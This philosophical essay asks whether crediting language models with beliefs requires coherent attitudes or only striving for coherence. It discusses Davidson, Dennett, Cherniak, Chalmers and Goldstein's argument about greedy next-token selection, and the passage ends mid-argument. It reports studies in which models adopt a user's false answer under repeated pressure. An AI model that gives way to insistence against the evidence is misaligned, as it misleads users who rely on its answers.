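# Does Attributing Cognition to AI Require Coherent Attitudes, or Only Striving for Coherence?

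## What the question asks and the terms it uses

People describe chatbots in the words they use for each other, saying that a chatbot "thinks" the meeting is on Thursday, "knows" French, or "wants" to help. Philosophers disagree about whether such descriptions are ever literally true of a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, and part of the disagreement concerns coherence. Human beliefs mostly fit together, and people who notice that two of theirs conflict tend to give one up. Some philosophers conclude that a system has beliefs only if its beliefs already fit together to a large or at least a minimal degree, which is called the achievement view. Queloz (2025), in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, defends a weaker requirement, the striving view, on which an observer must be able to interpret a language model as striving for coherence, even if it doesn't achieve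 it. Other philosophers require neither.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a person standing on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. The chatbot says no, because the wall is far too narrow. The next day, another user opens a new conversation with the same, unchanged chatbot, insists for several messages that astronauts have seen the wall from the Moon, and then asks the same question. This time the chatbot says yes. Does the chatbot believe that the wall is visible, believe that it is not, or believe nothing on the matter?

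A defender of the achievement view would check whether the chatbot's related answers are consistent. If its answers about the Moon's distance, the wall's width and the limits of human eyesight stay the same and agree with one another, a single conflict does little to rule out belief. If they change as easily as the answer about the wall, attributing belief is much harder to justify. A defender of the striving view would paste the first answer into the second conversation to see whether the chatbot acknowledges the conflict, withdraws one answer and keeps to the correction, or goes on affirming both. A philosopher who requires neither coherence nor striving for it would learn little from the conflict, and might instead ask whether some state inside the program carries information about the wall and guides what the program writes.

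### How one model comes to give both answers

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numerical weights that developers adjust by training instead of writing rules by hand. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain, the network takes a sequence of tokens and computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one:

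P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

For instance, "be" should get a high probability after "To be or not to". The program picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

A model's context is the text it works from at each step, usually the conversation so far. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, so the two conversations about the wall differ only in their context and, if the program draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, in which tokens are drawn. Some chatbots have a memory feature that carries notes from one conversation to another. Without one, the first answer is absent from the second conversation, and no step compares the two answers.

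The weights come from several rounds of training. In the first, the network learns to predict the next token across trillions of words of text, written by people who often disagree with each other. The resulting model continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked, favouring those that are helpful, honest and harmless. The most advanced models are also trained to solve problems, and learn to write out intermediate steps, called a "reasoning trace", before they answer. The later rounds matter for arguments about coherence because a contradiction can lead to a lower ranking or a wrong solution.

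Researchers have produced real cases much like that of the wall. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, yes/no questions about chakras. With nothing else in its context, the model got 77.8% right. The researchers then inserted a scripted conversation, not written by Gemma, in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. Accuracy on the same questions fell to zero, while accuracy on general factual questions fell only from 99% to 95%. Lampinen and colleagues find this more consistent with role play than with a change of belief. In another of their scripts, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the internal patterns that normally separate true answers from false ones reversed each time the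 speaker changed.

Models that give way under pressure differ in how readily they return to the correct answer. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in two different wordings and pressed a false answer on it for up to four turns. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, adopted the false answer in 300 of 313 cases. When asked again, it answered correctly in 24 of those 300 cases within the same conversation and in 267 in a fresh one. The two follow-ups were worded differently, but a smaller comparison with identical wording showed a similar pattern. The model gave 16 correct answers out of 46 with the full history in place, and 42 when the history held only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. A small model from DeepSeek gave way almost as often, in 62 of 67 cases, but returned to the correct answer within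 the same conversation all 62 times. Counting contradictions would make the two models look nearly alike, while measuring correction would clearly distinguish them. Both are far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, so the figures illustrate the problem but provide little evidence of its present extent.

The two answers about the wall, however, show inconsistency only if they come from a single believer, since two people can disagree without either being inconsistent. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs, and that each quasi-agent belongs to the memory thread of a conversation, not to the abstract model. On that account, the two answers come from two quasi-agents that disagree. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) sets out another view, on which a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model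 that produce its behaviour when it takes on a particular persona. One such mind can run in many conversations at once and hold contradictory beliefs in different branches, which the paper considers no stranger than a person believing different things at different times.

If Chalmers is right, contradictory answers in different conversations are weak evidence that any one believer is incoherent, and the evidence is stronger when the chatbot says both yes and no to the same user in the same conversation.

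### Attitudes, desires and interpretation

A propositional attitude is a mental state directed at a claim. Believing, hoping and doubting that a shop is open are different attitudes toward the same claim. Here, attributing cognition to a system means attributing propositional attitudes to it.

Conative attitudes, such as desires and intentions, move whoever has them toward an outcome. A woman who wants milk and believes the shop is open will set off for the shop, but the belief alone would not make her go. Conative attitudes matter to the dispute because "striving" sounds like a kind of wanting. If a system had to want coherence in order to strive for it, the striving view would require the system to have a desire before it could be credited with any other attitude. Queloz denies that striving in the relevant sense requires desire or consciousness.

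Interpretationism is an influential account of when a system has attitudes. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) use Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's formulation, on which a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. An interpreter proposes a set of beliefs and desires, works out what a rational agent with that set would do, and compares the result with what the system does. On this view, if the two match well enough, the system has those attitudes, and the interpreter doesn't need to look inside it for further evidence.

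In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply this to new names. A language model can draw a picture out of typed characters and coin a name for one of its parts. No human text used that name for that part, so the model cannot simply have inherited the reference from its training data. A simpler explanation is that the model intends the name to stand for the part, and for an interpretationist, a good explanation of that sort is enough to attribute the intention to the model.

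Coherence enters this definition through the word "rational", and Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, the best-known interpretationists, both emphasized it. If a system's statements constantly conflict, an interpreter who assumes that it is rational will find no set of beliefs that predicts what it does next. But "well enough" doesn't specify a threshold. Smolin and Wilder devised a way to measure how well such predictions work. They asked a model 16 differently framed questions about each of several hundred cases, including patients who might have chronic kidney disease. The questions included how probable the disease was, whether the patient should have a test, and whether the model would take a bet at given odds. From some of the answers they inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs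 of outcomes correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, and for weaker models much less often. The test covers only questions with two possible answers, in three settings, and Smolin and Wilder leave open whether interpretationism is the right account of belief. Still, the test gives a concrete meaning to the idea that a system's answers are coherent enough for talk of belief to be useful.

Other philosophers give more weight to a model's internal workings. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. According to Millière and Buckner's summary, Goldstein and Levinstein find good evidence that language models represent the world internally, but question whether those representations amount to stable beliefs, because the models' outputs shift with the prompt. The chatbot in the Great Wall case shows this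 kind of instability.

### Five dimensions of systematic thought

Saying that beliefs "fit together" conflates several things. Queloz separates five dimensions along which a body of thought can be more or less systematic. The examples here all concern mammals.

| Dimension | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | No contradictions | "Whales are mammals" next to "No animal that lives in the sea is a mammal" |
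| Coherence | Statements give each other rational support | "Whales are mammals" next to "Bern lies on the Aare": no conflict, but neither is a reason to accept the other |
| Comprehensiveness | No gaps | A survey of sea mammals that leaves out seals |
| Principledness | Particular claims fall under general ones | Separate notes that whales, seals and bats suckle their young, with no general statement about mammals |
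| Parsimony | Few principles | One law for whales, another for seals and another for bats, where a single law would cover them all |

In this list, "coherence" means only rational support. When philosophers ask whether a thinker's attitudes must cohere, they use the word to include consistency as well. The debate over attitudes is mainly about rational support and consistency, not comprehensiveness, since a person can have beliefs about whales without knowing all of zoology.

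All five come in degrees. A thousand statements with one contradiction among them are more consistent than a thousand with fifty. Improving one dimension can also worsen another. For example, the principle that all mammals bear live young covers whales, seals and bats, but it contradicts the fact that the platypus, a mammal, lays eggs. Adding a second principle for egg-laying mammals removes the contradiction but makes the account less parsimonious. Leaving out the platypus would also remove the contradiction, but the account would then be incomplete. There is therefore no single scale for how systematic a chatbot's answers are, and anyone who demands coherence has to specify which dimension they mean and how much of it is enough.

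In cognitive science, "systematicity" usually has a narrower meaning, the ability to recombine the parts of a thought. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out in 1988 that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This ability doesn't limit what a person believes. Someone who thinks that humans walk dogs can entertain the thought that dogs walk humans without accepting it. Queloz calls this inner structure of single thoughts microsystematicity, and the fit among many thoughts macrosystematicity. The chatbot in the Great Wall case may recombine "wall", "Moon" and "visible" correctly and still contradict itself.

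Fodor and Pylyshyn held that neural networks could not properly explain this ability, and the dispute is still open in 2026. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) re-examined a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni presented in 2023 as meeting the challenge. They found that it could learn rules that repeat a symbol two to eight times, as in its training, but not nine. They also argue that even systematic behaviour would not by itself explain why minds are systematic. On the other side, *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts Kenneth Aizawa's argument that the symbolic systems Fodor preferred do not guarantee systematicity either.

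### Constitutive conditions and norms

A chess player who leaves the queen undefended has made a bad move but is still playing chess. Someone who pushes the pieces around at random is not playing chess at all. The advice to protect the queen is a norm, meaning a standard for playing well. The rules about how pieces move are constitutive conditions, meaning that a person must have some regard for them to be playing chess.

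Nearly everyone accepts coherence as a norm for belief. People who contradict themselves are thinking badly, and psychologists have documented how often they do it, but nobody infers that people have no beliefs. The disputed claim is that coherence, or striving for it, is also constitutive of thinking, so that anything that falls too far short is not a thinker at all. Queloz, in *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability*, illustrates this kind of claim with an example adapted from the philosopher Andy Clark. A robot can do nothing but say "The cat is on the mat" whenever a cat is on a mat in front of it. There is little reason to credit the robot with that thought if it shows no grasp of related ones, such as that the mat is on the cat.

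Whether coherence is a norm for beliefs or a condition for having them affects what a chatbot's contradictions show. They show directly that the chatbot falls short of a norm. To conclude that it has no beliefs, a critic must also show that the degree of coherence it lacks is part of what it is to have beliefs, and no experiment on chatbots establishes this.

Chess also shows how the achievement and striving views differ. A child learning the game makes mostly illegal moves, but takes each one back as soon as someone points it out. An adult happens to make mostly legal moves, but shrugs when told that one was illegal. Only the adult is playing chess if playing requires that most moves be legal, and only the child is if it requires trying to follow the rules. Queloz takes the striving view of thought. Borrowing a term from Kant, he treats full systematicity as a regulative ideal, a goal that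 guides thinking but is never fully reached, and holds that only the striving is constitutive of thought.

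## The view that a thinker's attitudes must largely cohere

Donald Davidson, the best-known defender of the achievement view, wrote several essays on how people can contradict themselves. He held that such lapses can occur only in a mind whose attitudes mostly fit together. On his view, a being whose apparent attitudes conflicted everywhere would have no attitudes at all. By the same reasoning, a chatbot whose answers conflicted everywhere would believe nothing, however fluently it wrote.

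### From the content of a belief to coherence

The argument begins with what gives a belief its content. In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson discusses the philosopher Norman Malcolm's story of a dog chasing a cat. The cat runs toward an oak, swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple, and the dog barks at the oak. Malcolm thinks it right to say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, but Davidson can hardly make sense of the question whether the dog believes the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. He also doubts that the dog can think of anything as a tree. Someone who does so has many other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, and burn. None of these beliefs in particular is required, but without many like them there would be no reason to call a belief one about a tree.

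On this view, known as holism, a belief gets its content from its relations to other beliefs, and some of those relations are logical. *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson 2004) gives the example of someone who supposedly believes that it is about to rain, and who believes that whenever it rains it pours, but who does not believe that it is about to pour. One such lapse is intelligible. But if the supposed belief about rain also had no connection with getting wet or taking an umbrella, nothing would be left to make it a belief about rain.

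Davidson then asks how anyone finds out what another person believes. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), he imagines an interpreter who has no dictionary and no prior knowledge of the speaker's opinions. Kurt says "Es regnet" when it is raining near him. The interpreter can't work out what the sentence means without knowing what Kurt believes about the weather, or what Kurt believes without knowing what the sentence means. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, the interpreter breaks this circle by holding belief constant and solving for meaning. The interpreter assumes that Kurt is mostly right about his surroundings, and so takes "Es regnet" to mean that it is raining. This assumption is called the principle of charity. Davidson later divided it into a principle of correspondence, which says that the speaker's beliefs are largely true by the interpreter's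 standards, and a principle of coherence, which says that they are largely rational.

Davidson thinks charity is unavoidable for an interpreter, not just a useful habit. If a thought's place among other thoughts makes it the thought it is, an interpreter who gives it a very different place has described a different thought. An interpretation that makes Kurt's beliefs conflict everywhere therefore fails to identify any of them. Davidson concludes that "radical incoherence in belief is therefore impossible". According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, a paper on his method, norms of rationality always constrain the attribution of belief, and this is an essential feature of what belief is.

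Coherence here is a relation among attitudes, so a single false belief, however odd, is not incoherent on its own. Davidson once walked into his neighbour's house, a mirror image of his own, and settled into a chair. When the neighbour's wife offered him a drink, he thought her unusually kind, and when he noticed the strange furniture, he supposed that his wife had been rearranging. His belief that he was at home was wrong but not irrational in itself. If he was at fault, it was for clinging to the belief by inventing one explanation after another, against his own standards for weighing hypotheses. Similarly, a chatbot that says the Great Wall is visible from the Moon has made a mistake, but the mistake counts toward incoherence only in combination with its other answers.

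Davidson also says explicitly that this coherence does not come from speakers trying to be consistent. Their words and actions mean what they do because of how they fit together, whether or not anyone is trying. So his view clearly requires thinkers to achieve coherence, not just strive for it. One passage in *Problems of Rationality* gives some support to the striving view. Davidson says there that accepting a principle of reasoning consists mainly in thinking in accordance with it, but suggests that a further condition might be needed, for example that people conform more often when they have more time to think or when someone questions them as Socrates would. A thinker who met this condition would improve when a conflict was pointed out. Still, Davidson offers the condition as a possible supplement to thinking that already mostly conforms, not as a substitute for it.

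The conclusion of Davidson's argument is about which beliefs exist, but much of the reasoning is about which beliefs an interpreter can identify. Davidson connects the two by assuming that an observer can, in favourable conditions, tell what someone thinks. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) cites the philosopher William Child's distinction between two versions of this connection. Constitutive interpretationists hold that having a belief consists in being suitably interpretable as having it, while non-constitutive ones hold only that the two always go together. Either version is enough for Davidson's purpose. But someone who thinks that beliefs are structures in the head, which an observer might never manage to decode, can accept everything he says about Kurt and still think that a deeply incoherent believer is possible.

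Holism also supports a weaker requirement than coherence across a whole mind. A belief is about trees partly because of the thinker's related beliefs about soil, leaves and firewood, and beliefs about mortgages play no part in this. The argument from the oak tree therefore rules out a mind whose beliefs conflict everywhere, but it allows a person's beliefs about trees to conflict in places with their beliefs about mortgages, as long as each group is coherent.

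Davidson requires more than coherence. He argues that no one can have beliefs without the concept of a belief, which involves some grasp of the difference between how one takes things to be and how they are. He thinks only creatures with a language have that concept, so he denies that dogs have beliefs. Alan Turing proposed that a computer thinks if an interrogator cannot tell its answers from a person's. Davidson objects that the interrogator could learn from the answers that the machine has a command of syntax, but not that its words mean anything, because the interrogator cannot see what in the world causes the machine's words and because meaning requires a history of dealing with people and objects. A perfectly coherent chatbot could therefore still fail to meet his conditions.

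### Dennett on prediction and Williams on steadiness

Daniel Dennett bases a rationality requirement on prediction and, unlike Davidson, does not require a thinker to have language. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita quotes Dennett's procedure from "True Believers", in which the interpreter derives an object's beliefs and desires from what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose. Someone playing against a chess computer does this without thinking about it when they expect the machine to take an undefended queen because a rational opponent would.

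Coherence enters Dennett's account through the word "ought". In the same essay, he starts from an ideal agent who believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never believes two contradictory things, then lowers that standard as the agent's failures come to light. The ideal is a starting point for prediction, and no actual believer has to reach it. Dennett's version also counts far more creatures as believers than Davidson's does, since interpretationism, as Lederman and Mahowald stress, is compatible with very simple creatures having attitudes.

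This view may count too many things as thinkers. Dennett pointed out that one could treat a lectern as a perfectly rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. Those attitudes cohere perfectly, and the lectern never does anything that conflicts with them. As *AI Wellbeing* summarizes Dennett's answer, being interpretable suffices only when talk of beliefs and desires explains a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. Gravity explains the lectern's behaviour just as well, so it doesn't qualify. On this account, coherence counts only when it helps to explain behaviour that is otherwise hard to explain.

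In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Bernard Williams wrote that states which "change too often for internal reasons" are something like "propositional moods" rather than beliefs. A man who calls his job wonderful on Monday, hopeless on Tuesday and wonderful again on Wednesday, though nothing at work has changed, is expressing moods rather than opinions. Williams thought that dealing with other people helps to steady a person's mind, because they rely on what he tells them and expect it to hold the next day.

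The Orange Pill Wiki's entry on *Truth and Truthfulness* applies the remark to language models, whose outputs sound confident but shift with the conversation. Whether the remark fits depends on what counts as an internal reason. If a chatbot answers "yes" on one run and "no" on the next because the program drew different tokens at random, neither the facts about the wall nor the testimony about it has changed, and the comparison with moods is apt. If it changes its answer because a user insists that astronauts have seen the wall, the cause is external and is evidence of a kind, though poor. A person who gave way to the same user would seem gullible, not moody. The chatbot would be closer to Williams's description if its answer also changed with the user's tone or the order of the questions.

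### Believers who contradict themselves

The main objection to all of this is that people are often inconsistent and plainly have beliefs. Stephen Stich pressed it in "Dennett on Intentional Systems", published in 1981, drawing on the work of psychologists who study reasoning errors. A famous experiment of this kind, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983, describes a woman called Linda who studied philosophy and cares deeply about social justice. About 85% of participants judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. No coherent set of probabilities allows this, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller:

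P(teller and feminist) ≤ P(teller)

The natural way to describe the participants' mistake is that they had opinions about Linda that did not fit together. Stich uses such cases to pose a dilemma for Dennett. If having beliefs requires full rationality, no human being has any. If it requires less, Dennett has to say how much less and which failures are tolerable, and until he does, his appeal to rationality explains little.

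Dennett replied with the example of a boy who sells lemonade at twelve cents a glass and gives eleven cents change for a quarter. If the boy believes the change is correct, he must have a false belief about the price, the coin or the subtraction, yet he would answer questions about any of these correctly. Dennett concluded that no set of beliefs describes the mistake perfectly, and that explaining it requires looking at how the boy's mind works and where it slipped. Describing the boy in terms of beliefs is still useful for everything except the mistake itself. For instance, it lets us predict that he will be embarrassed when he hears about the mistake and will hand over two more cents.

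Some conflicts between beliefs last for years, which makes them harder to treat as gaps in an otherwise rational pattern than a lemonade seller's momentary slip. The philosopher David Lewis, who lived in Princeton, once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. When he finally considered all three beliefs together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast to southwest. Lewis described his earlier beliefs as fragmented, meaning that they were divided into overlapping groups, each of them consistent, and that different groups guided him in different situations.

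Other philosophers have developed the idea of fragmentation. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo point out that many people cannot name an English word ending in "mt", but agree at once that "dreamt" is one. To describe what such people know, Elga and Rayo recommend replacing the single list of a person's beliefs with a table of which information is available to that person for which task. Andy Egan argues that fragmentation can be an advantage. If a mind takes in some falsehoods automatically, as human perception may do, they do less harm in one fragment than if they spread to everything the mind believes. Eric Mandelbaum and Joseph Bendaña attribute fragmentation to how memory stores beliefs. On their account, the mind keeps beliefs in many separate structures and does not routinely check one against another, so two contradictory beliefs can persist as long as nothing activates both.

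These cases refute the view that a believer's attitudes must be consistent throughout, which neither Davidson nor Dennett held. They count less against the view that attitudes must largely cohere. Lewis's three beliefs were about a particular street and a particular railway, and he could have them only because he had thousands of orderly beliefs about streets, railways and compass directions. Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, tries to answer this defence. Many psychologists think that the mind contains modules, specialized parts that work largely on their own. Gibson argues that modules could conceivably be so irrational that the principle of charity could not accommodate them. If psychologists had good reason to attribute attitudes to such a module, there would be attitudes without the background of rationality that Davidson considers indispensable. But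 the example is convincing only to someone who already accepts that a part of a mind can have attitudes of its own, and that explanatory success in psychology is enough to establish that it does. A follower of Davidson could say that the module's states carry information and cause behaviour without being beliefs.

### Divided minds and minimal rationality

Davidson's account of how one person can hold contradictory beliefs resembles the later work on fragmentation. In his example, Carlos has twice failed his driving test, and his instructor has been discouraging. Carlos sees that the evidence points to a third failure. Because the thought is painful, he dwells on his charm and his acquaintance with the examiner until he believes that he will pass. He has not forgotten the evidence against him, since it still drives his effort to believe otherwise. In the strongest version of such a case,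 he believes both that he will pass and that he will not.

To describe this without contradiction, Davidson separates two claims that look alike. Let *p* be the claim that Carlos will pass.

- Carlos believes *p*, and Carlos believes not-*p*. This is possible.
- Carlos believes (*p* and not-*p*), and sees that the claim has this form. This is impossible, because nothing he could say or do would be good enough evidence for attributing such a belief to him.

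The difference matters only if Carlos can fail to put his two beliefs together. Davidson therefore supposes that a boundary in Carlos's mind separates them, and that the principle that one should go by all of one's evidence is excluded from one side. The boundary is part of an observer's best description of Carlos, not something he could find by introspection.

Davidson limits this device by requiring each part of a divided mind to be more consistent than the whole and to contain a supporting structure of beliefs and desires. A compartment holding a single sentence would fail this requirement. Without such a limit, an interpreter could draw a boundary wherever two beliefs conflict, and any jumble of sentences would count as coherent. The parts also overlap. Carlos's two beliefs contradict each other only because both draw on the same vast network of beliefs about tests, examiners and licences.

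Even so, Davidson concedes that dividing the mind is in tension with charity, since it lets an interpreter leave conflicts in place when the method is meant to remove them. He calls the balance "a matter of degree". Masako Ota (2005), in *不合理な信念はいかにして説明されるか?*, a Japanese paper on how to explain irrational beliefs, judges Davidson's solution hopeless because it seems inconsistent with holism, and prefers to explain such beliefs by the motives behind them. This criticism is too strong if holism requires only that each belief have enough related beliefs that cohere, because two overlapping parts of the mind can both supply them. It would succeed if holism required every belief to depend on every other.

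Christopher Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality*, from 1986, meets Stich's dilemma more directly, by stating a weaker requirement. Cherniak first shows how unrealistic the strong one is. Suppose that someone wants to check a set of beliefs for consistency with a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false. For *n* logically independent statements the table has 2ⁿ rows, so 138 statements need

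2¹³⁸ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁴¹ rows.

A computer that checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton would not finish in twenty billion years. Faster methods exist for many sets of statements, but the example makes it hard to believe that anyone achieves consistent beliefs by checking them all.

Instead of requiring full rationality, Cherniak asks only that a believer make some of the inferences that are appropriate given its beliefs and desires, and that it sometimes eliminate some of the inconsistencies that arise. He imagines a man, Smith, who does not want to die and knows that flames ignite petrol, but who holds a lit match over a petrol tank to see whether it is empty. Smith has failed to draw a very important inference, but he is still a believer because he draws many others. A creature that never drew any appropriate inferences would not be a believer, whatever sentences it produced.

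Cherniak requires a believer to resolve some of its inconsistencies sometimes, but he doesn't limit how many it can have. This puts his position closer to the striving view than Davidson's is, though the requirement is weak. He also denies that all possible believers must find the same inferences easy, so a believer could draw conclusions that most people can't and miss some that a child would draw. If he is right, a mistake no human would make is only weak evidence that a language model lacks beliefs, unless the model also fails to draw inferences that are easy for it.

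### Quasi-beliefs and a core of consistency

Chalmers applies a similar tolerance to language models, but the attitudes he attributes to them are quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. On his view, which he calls quasi-interpretivism, a system has a quasi-belief that *p* if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes *p*, and quasi-desires work the same way. Unlike interpretationists, Chalmers offers this only as a definition of a new term, and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. A language model that helps someone with a puzzle may quasi-believe that it has found the solution and quasi-desire to be helpful, and we can say so without taking a view about its mind.

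Chalmers considers the objection that language models are too unstable to be interpreted even in this way, and replies that an interpreter needs only a core of consistency. A model may lack quasi-beliefs in domains where its answers conflict and still have a great many in others. He thinks experience with current models suggests that the core is reasonably large. Dennett's reply about the lemonade seller has the same structure, but it concerns a single mistake rather than whole subjects.

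In a blog post about the paper, Benjamin Congdon objects that the core is smaller than it looks. When a user tells a chatbot to play a villain, its quasi-beliefs "invert instantly". Congdon thinks a state that one prompt can reverse is better described as a prediction fitted to the context than as anything psychological. But actors also speak as villains on request without changing their beliefs, and an interpreter who knows about the request will not take the lines as sincere. The objection is stronger when a chatbot's answers change without anyone asking it to perform.

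Partial consistency also need not amount to partial rationality. Suppose a manager decides to hire a friend and then looks for reasons. The friend has a good degree, so the manager writes a memo about the importance of education. If the degree had been poor, the manager would have praised experience instead. The memo contains relevant considerations, arranged as an argument, and much of it would be the same if the manager had reasoned honestly. Yet rationalizing is not a partial form of reasoning, because the manager started with the conclusion and would have kept it whatever the evidence. By analogy, a chatbot's answers might agree across many questions because it produces whatever sounds well supported in each context, and the agreement would then be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

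The analogy shows that an interpreter cannot rely on the amount of consistent output alone, and has to vary the circumstances and see whether the answers change when the evidence does. But the analogy does not show that the chatbot has no beliefs, because the manager has plenty. To write the memo, the manager needed a belief about the friend's degree and a good sense of what other people accept as a reason. Davidson describes irrationality as a disturbance of reason rather than its mere absence, and rationalization fits that description well. To argue against belief, the critic would need a case of something that rationalizes without having any beliefs, and whether a language model is such a case is the point in dispute.

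DeVita objects instead that quasi-attitudes give explanations that are psychological in name only and may hide whatever states a model really has. Chalmers could accept much of this. He admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, as Congdon notes, and that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of an apartment has them. For the achievement view, this means that if a core of consistency is enough only for the sort of state a vacuum cleaner has, the claim that language models have such a core doesn't settle whether they meet Davidson's condition for belief.

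### Whether anyone gives a threshold

None of these authors says how much coherence is enough. Davidson asks for a "large degree", Williams rules out changing "too often", Cherniak requires "some" inferences, and Chalmers requires a "core". Piers Rawling, writing about Davidson's principle of charity, asks what proportion of a person's beliefs must be true and whether anyone can quantify it. He leaves the question open.

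The percentage of a thinker's attitudes that must cohere would be hard to define, let alone justify. Nobody knows how to count beliefs. A person who believes that there are nine apples in a bowl presumably also believes that there are more than eight, more than seven and so on, and it is unclear whether these are one belief or many. Whether two attitudes conflict can also depend on how an interpreter describes them. Davidson imagines a tenant choosing among a large house at $1,000 a month, a medium one at $800 and a small one at $600. The tenant prefers the large house to the medium and the medium to the small, but the small to the large. These preferences seem to form a circle, with no best choice. Then the tenant explains that the small house beats the large one only when the medium one is not available. With all three on offer, the tenant takes the large house. Anyone counting the tenant's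 contradictions would first have to decide whether to accept this explanation.

Davidson thought that no list of principles could fix the limit in advance, because the same lapse may be intelligible in one mind and baffling in another. This is a reason to doubt that a threshold exists, but a vague condition can still have clear cases, just as some men are clearly bald even though no exact number of hairs makes a man bald. The robot that can say only "The cat is on the mat" fails the condition on any of these accounts, while an adult who misjudges Linda still meets it. Language models fall somewhere in between, where the vagueness is a serious limitation because two people can agree on every answer a model gives and still disagree about whether it has beliefs.

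Dennett's requirement that belief explain a system better than rival descriptions comes closest to a usable test, since it replaces a fixed amount of coherence with a comparison. In the case of the Great Wall, an observer could predict the chatbot's answers from the rule that it agrees with any user who insists for several messages. The rule explains the answers better than belief does, because it predicts both the "no" and the "yes", while neither the belief that the wall is visible nor the belief that it is not predicts both. But suppose the chatbot gives the same distance to the Moon however hard users push, and uses that figure correctly to calculate how long a signal takes to arrive. Then the hypothesis that the chatbot believes the figure explains its answers much better than the rule, which fails to predict them.

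Such a comparison is made separately for each subject, and its result depends on which rival explanations the observer can use. Someone who could calculate with all of a model's weights would predict the probability of every token without mentioning beliefs, and someone who could track every neuron might do the same for a person. If that counted as a better explanation, neither models nor people would have beliefs. The rivals must therefore be descriptions that an observer could actually use, and how simple they must be is also a matter of judgment.

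## Whether next-word prediction rules out enough coherence

If incoherence followed from the way language models produce text, no amount of training would make them meet Davidson's or Dennett's standard. Simon Goldstein argues for something close to this in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*. He tries to show that any program that chooses words by how likely they are to come next will contradict itself, accept bets that are certain to lose money, and have circular preferences. Since many theories of belief require some coherence, he thinks language models with these failures may not have beliefs.

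### How likely answers come to conflict

Goldstein makes three assumptions. The first, which he calls semantic coherence, is that the model's word probabilities respect meaning. For example, if "yes" has a probability of .4 after "Will Ann win the race?", then "no" has a probability of .4 after "Will Ann fail to win the race?" He thinks an ideally rational model would meet this condition, though some older models did not. They had learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space but could not answer "Who was the first woman in space?" The second assumption is that the model is uncertain, spreading its probability over several hypotheses. The third is that the model gets each question in a new conversation, where it cannot see its earlier answers.

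Suppose that exactly one of three runners, Ann, Bea and Cal, will win a race. The model gives "yes" a probability of .4 when asked whether Ann will win, .4 for Bea, and .8 for Ann or Bea. These probabilities are coherent. But if the program always outputs the most probable word, which Goldstein calls greedy selection, it will answer "no" for Ann, "no" for Bea and "yes" for Ann or Bea, and these answers cannot all be true.

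Some philosophers, including Ben Holguín, Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern, would not call this irrational. They hold that people may properly assert whichever answer they find most likely. A racing fan who gives the favourite a 30% chance may say that the favourite will win, and then agree that some other horse probably will. Goldstein turns to bets and choices instead of trying to refute them, because a view about assertion doesn't justify actions that guarantee a loss.

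### A sure loss

In the betting example, the model has to assign a probability to each result. It divides its probability among three hypotheses, each coherent on its own.

| | Weight | Ann wins | Bea wins | Ann or Bea wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | .4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | .3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hypothesis 3 | .3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most probable answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
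| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

When a user asks about Ann, "30%" is the most probable answer, with a probability of .4. Likewise, "40%" is the most probable answer about Bea. But hypotheses 2 and 3 give the same answer about the pair, so "30%" has a combined probability of .6 there and is more probable than "70%". Greedy selection picks the most probable answer to each question, so it can reject the answers of two less probable hypotheses when they differ but select their answer when they agree.

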